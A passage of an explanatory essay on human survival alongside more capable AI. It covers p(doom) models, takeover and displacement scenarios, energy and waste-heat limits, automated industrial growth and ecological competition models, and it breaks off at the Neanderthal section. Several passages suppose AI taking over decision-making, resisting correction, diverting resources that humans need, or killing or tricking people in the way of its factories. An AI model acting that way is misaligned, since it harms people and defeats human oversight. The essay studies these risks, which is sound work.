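# Human survival alongside more capable AI: what decides whether people keep land, energy and other resources

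## What could happen to humans who share the planet with more capable AI?

Researchers in AI safety, economics and philosophy study what could happen to people if they share the Earth with AI systems that outperform them at almost everything. People might die out, live on an allowance or go on supporting themselves, and which of these happens depends largely on physical resources. People need farmland, fresh water, energy and breathable air. Data centres, factories and robots also need land, energy and materials, and at least at first they would draw on the same planet.

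"More capable AI" here means AI that does nearly all economically and militarily useful work better or more cheaply than humans. The definition includes price because a machine that drafts contracts slightly worse than a lawyer, but at a hundredth of the price, would still take most of the lawyer's clients. It includes military work because property and law ultimately depend on somebody's ability to enforce them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) similarly defines "transformative AI" as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Neither definition requires the AI to be conscious or hostile. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, points out that even AIs of human ability could threaten humanity by their numbers, if millions of them were in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems.

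Systems in late 2026 do not meet the definition, and people who measure how far short they fall disagree widely. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, rate models for the evaluation group METR by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR's original plot showed that length doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and finds some capabilities still improving exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour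 tasks, up from 13%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none reached the standard the group expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google and found that the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long, at an 80% success rate. All of these results are for work done at a computer, while the definition also covers farming, mining, building and fighting.

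### Survival, resources and control

People who disagree about whether humanity would "make it" are often answering different questions. One is whether humans survive. Another is whether they keep resources, meaning they hold enough land, energy and other goods to live on, by right rather than as a favour. A third is whether they keep control, meaning they can make decisions that bind AI systems, including the decision to switch them off.

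On an imaginary island, a thousand people live with a far larger number of AI systems. If the AI systems write all the laws and run the courts, and the courts uphold every islander's deed to a farm, the islanders survive and keep their resources but have no control. If the AI systems instead own the farms and hand out rations, everybody still eats, but the islanders have lost both resources and control, and they go hungry if the rations stop. In a third case, an elected human council keeps a working off switch, while the fifty families who own the farmland lease all of it for data centres, which pay more than farmers can. Humans control this island, but the other families may still starve unless the council does something about the leases.

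Published estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about a catastrophe for humanity, tend to blur these distinctions. Growiec and Prettner build theirs from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over decision-making (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and, if the goals start out right, that the AI resists correction when they later go wrong (p₄). Then

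p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first term is 0.12 and the second 0.056, so the probability of doom is about 18%. But humans lose control whenever the AI arrives and takes over, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The difference is the probability of what Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", the best outcome in their model. In it, humans permanently give up control to a benevolent AI, which runs everything while people enjoy the proceeds.

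This model has no separate branch for whether people keep land, energy and other resources. Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over, although they expect machines to outcompete people for work on price. Their tree leaves out the case of the island with the off switch.

### The range of outcomes

Writers on the subject mostly describe six outcomes, and two terms help to tell them apart. A takeover is an event in which AI systems seize effectively all power against humans' wishes. Displacement is a process in which humans lose the resources they live on because AI uses those resources or outbids humans for them, whether or not anyone intends harm. Either can happen without the other.

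| Outcome | Do humans survive? | Do they keep resources? | Do they keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Displacement to a remnant | A small number do | Only what AI has no use for | No, or in name only |
| Enslavement | Yes, while their work is worth their keep | No | No |
| Kept as dependants | Yes, while the keeper provides | No, they get an allowance | No |
| Property under shared law | Yes, if they own enough | Yes | In part, or not at all |
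| Human control of AI | Yes, unless humans misuse it | It depends on how humans share | Yes |

An AI could cause human extinction without setting out to kill anyone. In the simplest failure that Growiec and Prettner model, the AI maximises some good other than human consumption and diverts energy and materials to it, and people die because they no longer have enough. In a subtler version, the AI looks after most of what people consume, but its goals omit one necessity, such as fresh water, oxygen or a bearable air temperature. Supplying that necessity uses resources without advancing the AI's goals, so the AI cuts the supply to the minimum. If separating the necessity from everything else requires a technology that doesn't exist yet, people live well until the AI invents it.

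One outcome can also give way to another over the course of a century. Dependants become a remnant or die out if their keeper loses interest, and owners under shared law become dependants once they have sold what they own.

### From Butler to the survival stories

The idea that humans could become dependants of machines is older than the computer. In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who signed it "Cellarius" and later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, evolving much faster than plants and animals, and concluded that people were building their own successors. He thought humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off tame than wild.

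Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them, which made the interests of the two races inseparable. Butler saw that this would hold only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and that people were eager to help them do so. The letter then calls for the destruction of every machine. If that was already impossible, Butler added, human servitude had begun. The letter is half-satirical, but it describes quite exactly how people could survive without control, because machines find them useful and not because machines are fond of them.

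The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly summarizes. In three of them, superintelligence never arrives because a surveillance state bans the research ("1984"), people return to pre-technological life ("Reversion") or humans drive themselves extinct by other means ("Self-destruction"). In "Gatekeeper", a single superintelligence prevents any other from being built and otherwise interferes as little as it can. Humans disappear in "Conquerors", where AI gets rid of them as a threat or a waste of resources, and in "Descendants", where they accept being replaced and regard the AIs as their children. Humans live under AI rule in "Benevolent Dictator", "Protector God" and "Zookeeper", and keep a superintelligence confined in "Enslaved God". The remaining two futures depend on how property is treated. In "Libertarian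 Utopia", property rights allow humans and superintelligences to live side by side, while in "Egalitarian Utopia", humans, human-machine hybrids and uploaded minds coexist because property has been abolished and everyone has a guaranteed income.

None of the twelve scenarios involves forced human labour, and only the AI is enslaved. The word "dependants" covers very different experiences. The benevolent dictator's subjects mostly approve of their situation, while the zoo's inmates lament theirs, even though the two scenarios are the same on resources and control. A list of this kind cannot show which future is likely, or why. The only explanation given for the libertarian case is "thanks to property rights", which leaves open why a superintelligence would honour a human's title to a field it could use.

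Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive AI. They start from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these premises is false, and each story gives a way it could be. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough, but money and talent keep making AI more capable. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research, but a ban needs the whole world to agree while each party gains by defecting. Under alignment, powerful AI exists but has goals that keep it from destroying people. This is difficult because the goals of AI and humans are likely to conflict, both because resources are scarce and because humans plan to control AI. Under oversight, people reliably detect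 and disable any system that has destructive goals, but oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful.

The four stories work like layers of safety, any one of which is enough. To estimate the overall risk, Cappelen and colleagues take each layer in turn, suppose that the earlier ones have failed, and ask how likely it is to hold. If each layer had an even chance of holding, the risk would be 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 6%. But in a world that already has more capable AI, both plateau layers have failed, so the risk on the same assumption is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%.

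They count humanity as surviving only if, over the next few thousand years, it avoids extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. Humanity can still survive by this standard if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in private. The standard is sensible for their purpose, but people could meet it while owning nothing. Property under shared law also fits awkwardly into their scheme. An AI might leave people's land alone without caring about them or fearing shutdown, because it would lose more than it gained by breaking contracts. This could be classed as alignment, since the AI's goals do hold it back, but its circumstances would explain its restraint as much as its goals.

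### Some concepts from economics

Arguments about who ends up with the land and energy use a handful of ideas that are simple enough once spelled out.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage, so the amount added each year keeps rising. A quantity growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years for an economy growing at 3%. Growiec and Prettner expect a fully automated economy to grow at something closer to the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20% to 30% a year, so it would double every 2.6 to 3.8 years. A doubling every four months, as in METR's original plot of task length, is an eightfold increase every year. Exponential growth uses up a fixed supply abruptly. Something that uses 1% of the supply will need all of it in fewer than seven doublings, and one doubling before that it still uses only half.

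The subsistence cost is what a human or machine needs each year to keep going and replace itself. For a human, that includes food, water, shelter and raising children; for a machine, it includes electricity, cooling, spare parts and building a successor. A person whose income stays below this cost for long will die, however rich the economy is on average.

A fixed factor is an input to production whose supply cannot be increased, such as land or the sunlight that reaches Earth. Farmers grow more wheat when demand for it rises, but higher demand for land only raises its price.

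Economists use "rent" to mean income from owning something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose a farmer clears $30,000 a year from a field, and a hired hand would do the same work for $20,000. The farmer earns $20,000 by working and $10,000 by owning the field. If machines push the price of that labour down to $1,000 and the field still brings in $30,000, the owner's rent rises to $29,000, while the hired hand loses almost all the income from that work.

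The discount rate is how much less an agent values a gain for each year that the gain is delayed. Economists usually write it as ρ and multiply a gain t years away by e^(−ρt). At 5% a year, a gain a century away is worth less than 1% of the same gain today, while at 0.1% it is worth about 90%. A patient AI, meaning one with a low discount rate, therefore loses little that it values by leaving a valley to its inhabitants for another fifty years. But it also saves and reinvests more than impatient humans do, so it may eventually own the valley.

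Which of the six outcomes happens depends on how much humans and machines need the same things, how soon machines need all of them, whether a slower-growing population can persist alongside a faster-growing one, and whether people can still earn a living by working. It also depends on who owns the land and energy, and whether stronger AI has reasons to respect that ownership. If those protections fail, the outcome depends only on how long AI needs people to keep it running and how much it cares whether they live.

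## How much do humans need, and how soon would a growing AI economy need the same things?

A human body runs on about 100 watts, all of it from food. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky multiplies that by eight billion people and gets 800 gigawatts (a gigawatt is a billion watts), which is close to the least humanity could survive on. People also use energy to heat homes, smelt steel and fly aeroplanes. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). That is about 2,400 watts per person, 24 times what the body needs.

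Sunlight provides far more power than either figure. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) starts from 1,360 watts per square metre at the top of the atmosphere. Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that catches the light, so the average over the whole planet is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, ice and bright ground reflect 30% of it. The remaining 238 watts per square metre, over 510 million square kilometres, add up to about 121,000 terawatts.

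Human energy use is about 0.016% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 0.011% of the sunlight that reaches it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) puts it at about 0.1%, which is roughly nine times too high. The paper's argument doesn't depend on this figure, and the error matters less if energy use grows exponentially. Energy use would increase ninefold in about 75 years at 3% annual growth, or in about three years if it doubled annually.

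Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose in proportion, people would need around 200 terawatts, still less than 0.2% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

Land is much scarcer. Solar panels covering all of Earth's land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts, or 40 watts per square metre averaged over day and night, according to Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4*. Farms and pasture take up roughly a third of the world's land, or about 6,000 square metres per person, and supply each person with 100 watts of food. Solar panels on the same area would deliver 240,000 watts.

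Binder's *AI industrial takeoff part 1* estimates that a robot uses about 1 kilowatt of electricity and an eight-chip AI server about 12. At those rates, the land that feeds one person could power 240 robots or 20 servers. By a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computing power, each server could do the work of more than a hundred people. That estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low, but even if each server did only a hundredth as much work, the 20 servers could do the work of about twenty people on land that would otherwise feed one.

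### What AI uses now

AI's present share of all this is small. McKibben's *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?* cites the journalist Debra Kahn's figure that data centres make up roughly 4.4% of US electricity demand. US demand averages a little under 500 gigawatts, so data centres draw about 20, some of which goes to storing email and streaming films rather than to AI. Twenty gigawatts is about a thousandth of the world's energy supply, or as much as 200 million people get from food. Solar panels covering 500 square kilometres, less than the area of Chicago, could provide it.

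Forecasts of how fast computing's electricity use will grow have a poor record. McKibben cites a warning from the energy analyst Amory Lovins that the US coal industry predicted in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020, and that hundreds of unneeded power plants were built as a result. The Energy Institute does count data centres and AI among the new drivers of electricity demand, which rose 3% in 2025 while total energy supply rose 1.7%. Even so, US data centres would have to double their consumption ten times to use as much energy as humanity uses today.

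But more capable AI would run mines, steelworks and building sites as well as data centres, so the whole 19 terawatts is the better starting point for a projection.

### Six doublings

Energy use would have to double six times, from 19 terawatts to about 1,200, to equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. At 3% growth a year, that would take about 140 years. Resilience's *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011) gives a similar rate for the US, where energy use has typically grown 2.9% a year since 1650. At last year's worldwide rate of 1.7%, it would take about 250 years, and if energy use doubled every year, it would take six years.

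Energy use can grow more slowly than output. By the Energy Institute's figures, the world economy grew 14-fold over the past 75 years while energy demand grew only six-fold, so energy demand rose about 60% with each doubling of output. At that ratio, output would have to double almost nine times for energy use to double six times. There is still plenty of waste to cut, since about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat before it does anything useful, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one.

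Heavy industry, which would largely make up a fast-growing machine economy, has less room to become more efficient. The best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, according to *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Electrification and better plants together might delay the 1% mark by two or three doublings of energy use. That is half a century or more at 3% annual growth, but only two or three years if energy use doubles every year.

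### What that much heat would do

Fossil fuels now provide 86% of the world's energy. With the same mix of sources, an economy of 1,200 terawatts would use up the known reserves of coal, oil and gas in less than two years, because it would burn more than 600 billion tonnes of carbon a year and the reserves hold about a trillion. Burning them would also severely damage the climate. Wind and hydropower are too limited in scale, leaving nuclear power and sunlight.

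Nuclear plants emit no carbon dioxide when they run, but they release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in atoms. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Electricity warms the chips it runs through, and a moving car warms its brakes and the air. Balbi and Lingam therefore treat waste heat as roughly equal to energy use. Waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, far less than the 2.7 watts from the greenhouse gases humans have added.

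To find the warming from a larger amount, they balance the heat coming in against the heat going out. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Earth warms until the extra radiation carries off the extra heat:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

Here T₀ is Earth's average temperature, 288 kelvin (15°C), F is the sunlight Earth absorbs, 238 watts per square metre, and Q is the waste heat, also in watts per square metre. If waste heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight, Q is about 2.4 watts per square metre and the warming is 288 × (1.01^(1/4) − 1), or 0.7°C.

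The true figure would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere that warming itself causes. For waste heat of 1.2 watts per square metre, the formula gives 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. Waste heat of 2.4 watts per square metre is nearly as much as today's greenhouse gases contribute, and those gases have already warmed the planet by more than a degree. So 1% would add roughly as much climate change as people have caused so far, which would be serious, but people could survive it.

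Rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide, according to modelling that Balbi and Lingam cite. Waste heat would cause that much warming if it reached 8.6% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, which is about nine doublings from today's level. At 12°C, or about ten doublings, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. At 42°C, after about twelve doublings, the planet would begin to lose its liquid water.

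### Why solar power needs so much land

Solar panels add less heat than a reactor supplying the same power, because the ground beneath them would have absorbed most of the same sunlight anyway. Some of that energy now becomes electricity before it becomes heat, but the only extra heat comes from light that the bare ground would have reflected. In the ideal case that Balbi and Lingam work out, perfectly black and efficient panels add 30% as much heat as the reactor.

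Real panels do worse than that. A panel that turns a fifth of the sunlight into electricity has to take in five watts of sunlight for every watt it delivers. If it is almost black and lies on pale desert that used to reflect 30% of the light, it adds about 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A nuclear plant releases about three, since it turns only a third of its heat into electricity. On dark forest or open sea, a panel adds almost no heat. The extra heat in deserts is awkward because they are sunny and sparsely populated, so they would otherwise be the obvious place to build.

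Solar panels supplying 1,200 terawatts would also cover a fifth of Earth's land, an area about the size of Africa. Seven doublings would take two-fifths of the land and eight would take four-fifths. Farms and pasture already occupy a third, so the panels could fit on other land through the seventh doubling but would need farms and pasture during the eighth. Floating panels on the ocean would delay this by a doubling or two.

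The table below shows the effects of repeatedly doubling energy use from today's 19 terawatts. The warming figures use Balbi and Lingam's formula, and the land figures assume that solar panels covering all land would supply 6,000 terawatts. If energy use doubled every year, the number of doublings in the first column would also be the number of years.

| Doublings | Power (terawatts) | Years at 3% growth | Warming if reactors supply it | Share of land if panels supply it |
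|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0 | 0.01°C | 0.3% |
| 3 | 150 | 70 | 0.1°C | 3% |
| 6 | 1,200 | 141 | 0.7°C | 20% |
| 7 | 2,400 | 164 | 1.4°C | 40% |
| 8 | 4,900 | 188 | 2.8°C | 80% |
| 9 | 9,700 | 211 | 5.6°C | More than all of it |
| 10 | 19,000 | 234 | 11°C | More than all of it |
| 12 | 78,000 | 281 | 38°C | More than all of it |

### How fast could a robot-built industry double?

At 3% growth, none of this is urgent. The argument for worrying sooner depends on the claim that industry without human workers could grow far faster, which Binder supports with unusually concrete data.

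The method is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other: how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses, how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. Binder supposes that robots and AI replace all the workers while production methods stay as they were in 2017, and asks how fast the industries could expand together if everything they made went into expansion. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this. In matrix form:

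x = (A + D + gB)x

The list x gives the yearly output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each unit of output, A is the materials and parts an industry uses up, D is the equipment that wears out, and B is the equipment it has to own. Everything the economy makes is used up in production, replaces worn-out equipment or adds to the stock of equipment.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment to produce. Then 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5g, where g is the growth rate, so g is 0.8 a year and output doubles in ten months. This growth rate depends heavily on robots working day and night. If the factories stood idle half the time, each dollar of output would need a dollar's worth of equipment, so growth would halve and doubling would take 21 months.

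With the real tables, Binder finds that output could double roughly once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The cost of the robots hardly affects the result, because one that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. According to *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would double in just over two years with factories running at their present hours. The same instalment cites other estimates of about a year that also assume full automation, including one by Davidson and Hadshar in 2025.

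Industry doesn't already grow like this because a new factory is useless without people to staff it, and people take decades to raise. So today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and much of the rest replaces what has worn out.

The first doublings would be slower, because today's economy makes many restaurant meals but few machine tools. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two years to double again. If the remaining four doublings took a year each, and the rest of the energy supply kept pace, the economy would reach 1,200 terawatts about ten years after full automation. If those doublings took two years each, it would take about fourteen years.

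*The AI industrial explosion part 4* looks for a physical limit on how much faster better technology could make the economy grow. It uses the energy payback time, which is how long an energy system takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day has a payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than one tenth per day, so it needs about a week to double, even if everything else needs no energy. For solar power built with present methods, the payback time is 1.6 years.

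Binder then designs a solar power system to reproduce as fast as possible. Its panels are thin films that last only a year, since there is little point in making them last twenty-five in an economy that doubles every few months. After including factories, power lines, storage and transport delays, Binder gets a minimum doubling time of ten days to a month. At a month per doubling, 19 terawatts would grow to about 1,200 in half a year.

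This is a limit, not a forecast. The solar cells it relies on do not yet exist at industrial scale. It also covers only energy, and Binder concedes that robots and chips might slow growth more because their supply chains are longer. The estimate of one to two years per doubling is much better supported, because every process it relies on has already run at scale.

### What could slow it down

The weakest point in Binder's argument is the assumption that machines can do everything, including maintenance, construction and repairs in awkward places. Binder says that current systems aren't close. Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. *AI industrial takeoff part 1* describes this forecast as, in effect, a prediction that full automation won't happen, and that seems right. Anyone who accepts full automation and still expects 3% growth has to identify a bottleneck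 in the tables.

If only a few jobs are hard to automate, the delay may be short. If humans were still needed for one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. Binder expects that machines would be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

Advanced chips are a harder problem. In the comments on *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, one reader argued that chip production was plausibly the main obstacle because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, but acknowledged not having examined them in detail and said that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in the tables. The objection remains open because chips could still limit growth, despite their small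 share of the cost, if nobody can build the plants quickly at any price.

Oil would be the first raw material to run short, because a fourfold expansion of the economy would use up most of the reserves. An economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double. Growth would barely slow even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed two or three times as much equipment to extract, because mining is only about 1% of output.

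The fast-reproducing solar design is more vulnerable to material shortages. It would exhaust today's reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, though seawater holds more iodine and other designs could do without caesium. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* predicts that copper will become a problem only after panels cover most of the land. But by the paper's own figures, the design would use up today's copper reserves at about 1,100 terawatts, when panels cover less than a fifth of the land. Aluminium could replace much of the copper, but it would make motors and transformers about 1.3 times larger, which would be acceptable in most factories.

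Another reader of *AI industrial takeoff part 1* asked who would buy all this output, since factories make things because somebody wants them, and nobody needs a new car every other day. One reply compared the situation to landing on an alien planet and building automated factories among the local animals. The factories can keep doubling whether or not the animals want the products. If the animals have something the factories need, the builders can trade for it, trick them out of it, push them aside or kill them. Another reply pointed to arms races, which have no natural limit on spending.

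If only human wants drove growth, it might well level off once everyone lived like a wealthy American. Reaching that level would take three or four doublings and around 200 terawatts, which solar panels could supply from 3% of the land. The danger begins if growth continues past that point. It would take up a fifth of the land or more only if someone wanted more industry for its own sake or to gain power over others, as governments in an arms race or AI systems with ambitions of their own would.

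Governments could also forbid the expansion. Binder doubts that a ban would last, because a country that refused to expand would leave the profits and weapons to another, and if production doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival. Binder's prediction about a ban is a guess about politics that can't be tested with an input-output table.

### When would moving into space help?

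Balbi and Lingam describe three options for a species whose energy use grows exponentially. It can keep growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable, stop growing, or move its industry into space, where it can generate power and shed heat over a much wider area. They do not settle whether it could move its industry soon enough.

Using space relieves the Earth only if the work itself moves there. Orbiting mirrors and panels that send power down to the surface save land, but the energy still ends up warming the planet. A sunshade could cancel that warming. Blocking 1% of incoming sunlight would offset 1,200 terawatts of waste heat, but it would also reduce the light reaching solar panels and crops by 1%.

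Timing is the main difficulty. Suppose space industry starts today with one gigawatt and doubles every year, as industry on Earth does. In six years, Earth's industry reaches 1,200 terawatts and space industry reaches 64 gigawatts, about 1/19,000 as much. If construction on Earth then stopped, space industry would need another fourteen years to catch up. If it doubled every month instead, it would reach 1,200 terawatts less than two years after starting. So space industry relieves the pressure on Earth in time only if it grows much faster than industry here, or if whoever controls the machines is willing to wait, as an AI might be.

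Exponential growth would also soon reach the limits of the solar system. The Sun puts out about 380 trillion terawatts, of which Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Energy use would match the Sun's total output after 44 doublings from today's level, which would take 44 years if it doubled every year.

The collectors around the Sun would begin to shade the Earth long before the last of them was built. If they were spread evenly and caught 1% of the Sun's light, Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight and cool by 0.7°C, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula run in reverse. Between three and four doublings later, they would catch 10%, and Earth would be more than 7°C colder than it is now, which is colder than in the last ice age. Yudkowsky points out that the owners could leave a gap for Earth's sunlight by giving up 4.5 parts in ten billion of their energy, but he expects them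 to do so only if they care about something living on Earth.

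## Does the faster-growing population always drive out the slower one?

Machines would not necessarily crowd people out by multiplying faster. An industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in a decade, while the human population grows by less than 1% a year. But in the models ecologists have used for about a century to study competition among plants, animals and microbes, growth rate matters much less than this gap might suggest. A slow-growing population can survive indefinitely beside a fast-growing one if the two live on different things.

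The ecologist Garrett Hardin wrote in 1960 that "complete competitors cannot coexist". Two populations that need exactly the same resources in the same place can't both last, because even a slight advantage adds up over the generations. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, raises this principle in connection with AI but leaves open whether AI and humans share a niche, meaning the resources and conditions a population depends on. They clearly share part of one, since both use land and energy.

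### The competition equations

The standard model of partial overlap dates from the 1920s, when the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked it out independently. With humans as population 1 and machines as population 2, the equations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + a₁₂N₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + a₂₁N₁)/K₂)

N₁ is the number of humans, and dN₁/dt is how fast that number changes. The growth rate r₁ is how fast humans would multiply if they had unlimited room. K₁ is their carrying capacity, the largest number the available resources could sustain if there were no machines. The overlap a₁₂ is how much of that capacity one machine uses up. If it is 0.05, every twenty machines leave room for one fewer person.

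The fraction is therefore the share of human carrying capacity already in use, and one minus the fraction is the share still free. The human population grows at nearly its full rate when almost all of that capacity is free, stops growing when none is, and shrinks when the two populations together need more than is available. The second equation works the same way for machines.

Binder's estimates of how many machines could run on the land that feeds one person imply an overlap of 0.05 for an AI server and about 0.004 for a robot.

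To find out whether both populations can last, suppose that machines have filled their carrying capacity and only a handful of humans remain. N₁ is then close to zero and N₂ equals K₂, so humans multiply at a rate of r₁(1 − a₁₂K₂/K₁). They recover if a₁₂K₂ is less than K₁. By the same reasoning, a few machines can spread through a world full of humans if a₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. When both conditions hold, each population bounces back whenever it becomes rare, and the two settle at the levels where neither changes:

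N₁ = (K₁ − a₁₂K₂)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − a₂₁K₁)/(1 − a₁₂a₂₁)

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ appear in neither the conditions nor the final population sizes, which depend on overlap and carrying capacity. They affect how quickly the populations reach those sizes. If only one of the populations can recover from being rare, it drives out the other, however slowly it grows. Growth rates can affect which population wins only if neither can recover from being rare, because then a head start matters.

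Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion people without machines, or 100 billion machines without people. Each machine takes up 0.05 of the room a person needs, and each person takes up 0.5 of the room a machine needs. At full capacity, machines would take up 0.05 × 100 billion, or 5 billion, of the 10 billion places for people. The human population would settle at 5 billion / (1 − 0.05 × 0.5), or about 5.1 billion, alongside about 97 billion machines.

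If the machines' carrying capacity rose to 1,000 billion and nothing else changed, they would use 50 billion human places. Only 10 billion exist, so humans would die out. Each machine would take no more than before, but there would be ten times as many. The human population would fall to 2.6 billion at a machine capacity of 150 billion, to half a billion at 190 billion, and to zero at 200 billion. Keeping about 5 billion people alongside 1,000 billion machines would require a tenfold smaller overlap, 0.005. The key quantity is therefore a₁₂K₂, the total amount of what humans need that machines would take.

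Growth rates do decide how much time people have to respond. Suppose the human population grows by 1% a year when it has room, and machines fill their capacity within a few years. The first example then still has more than 7 billion people after a century, while in the second the human population falls by 4% to 5% a year, halving roughly every 14 to 17 years. A real famine could reduce the population far faster, because the equation ties the speed of the decline to how fast people have children in good times.

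The equations also treat carrying capacities and overlap as fixed. An AI economy would invent ways to raise its own capacity, which is how the first example turns into the second. It might also raise human capacity by improving farming. A machine that grows more food than it displaces has a negative overlap. The equations leave out laws, trade and intentions, though *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI whose reproduction depends on how humans respond to it.

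### The population that can live on least

The Lotka–Volterra equations don't model the resource explicitly. The American ecologist David Tilman added it and found that when several populations depend on one scarce resource, the winner is the one that can sustain itself at the lowest level of that resource, a level ecologists call R*. Each population grows while the resource is above its own R*, and uses more of it as it grows. The population with the lowest R* can still grow when the others can't, so it draws the resource down until they starve.

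One common way to model this makes births depend on the resource level R:

yearly growth = bR/(R + h) − m

Here b is the highest possible birth rate, h is the resource level at which the birth rate is half of b, and m is the death rate. R* is the resource level at which growth is zero, which is mh/(b − m). Take a fast population with b = 1, h = 9 and m = 0.1, and a slow one with b = 0.2, h = 0.5 and m = 0.1. When the resource is plentiful, the fast population grows by 90% a year and the slow one by 10%. But R* is 1 for the fast population and 0.5 for the slow one. The fast population takes a large early lead, then dies out as the slow one draws the resource below 1.

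Roberts and Bricher (2018), following Hardin, write in *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals* that the population with the higher growth rate replaces the other. This is true if both populations need the same things and "growth rate" means growth under the crowded conditions they share. It can be false if the term means growth with plenty of room, which is what Binder's doubling times measure.

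So rapid doubling does not by itself prove that machines would drive people out. But machines also seem to need much less land. A robot's solar panels take up about 25 square metres, compared with the 6,000 needed to feed a person, and they also work on land too dry or too cold for any crop.

Two populations can coexist on two scarce resources if each can survive on less of a different one than the other population can, and each mostly uses the resource that limits its own growth. For example, people might run short of fertile soil while machines ran short of copper. In experiments with plankton, the species that can survive on the least of the limiting resource (the one with the lowest R*) has usually taken over, and species with different limiting nutrients have often coexisted, but nobody has measured R* for an economy of robots.

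### What happened to the Neanderthals

The closest precedent for one intelligent population replacing another is the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Modern humans reached Europe about 44,000 years ago, and the last reliably dated Neanderthal sites are about 39,000 years old. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (2008), Banks, d'Errico and colleagues combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two populations exploited similar niches. Both hunted large herbivores, though modern humans ate more fish.

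How large an advantage would modern humans have needed? Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gives Neanderthals (N) and modern humans (C) the same birth rate F, which falls as the two together fill the land, and slightly different death rates:

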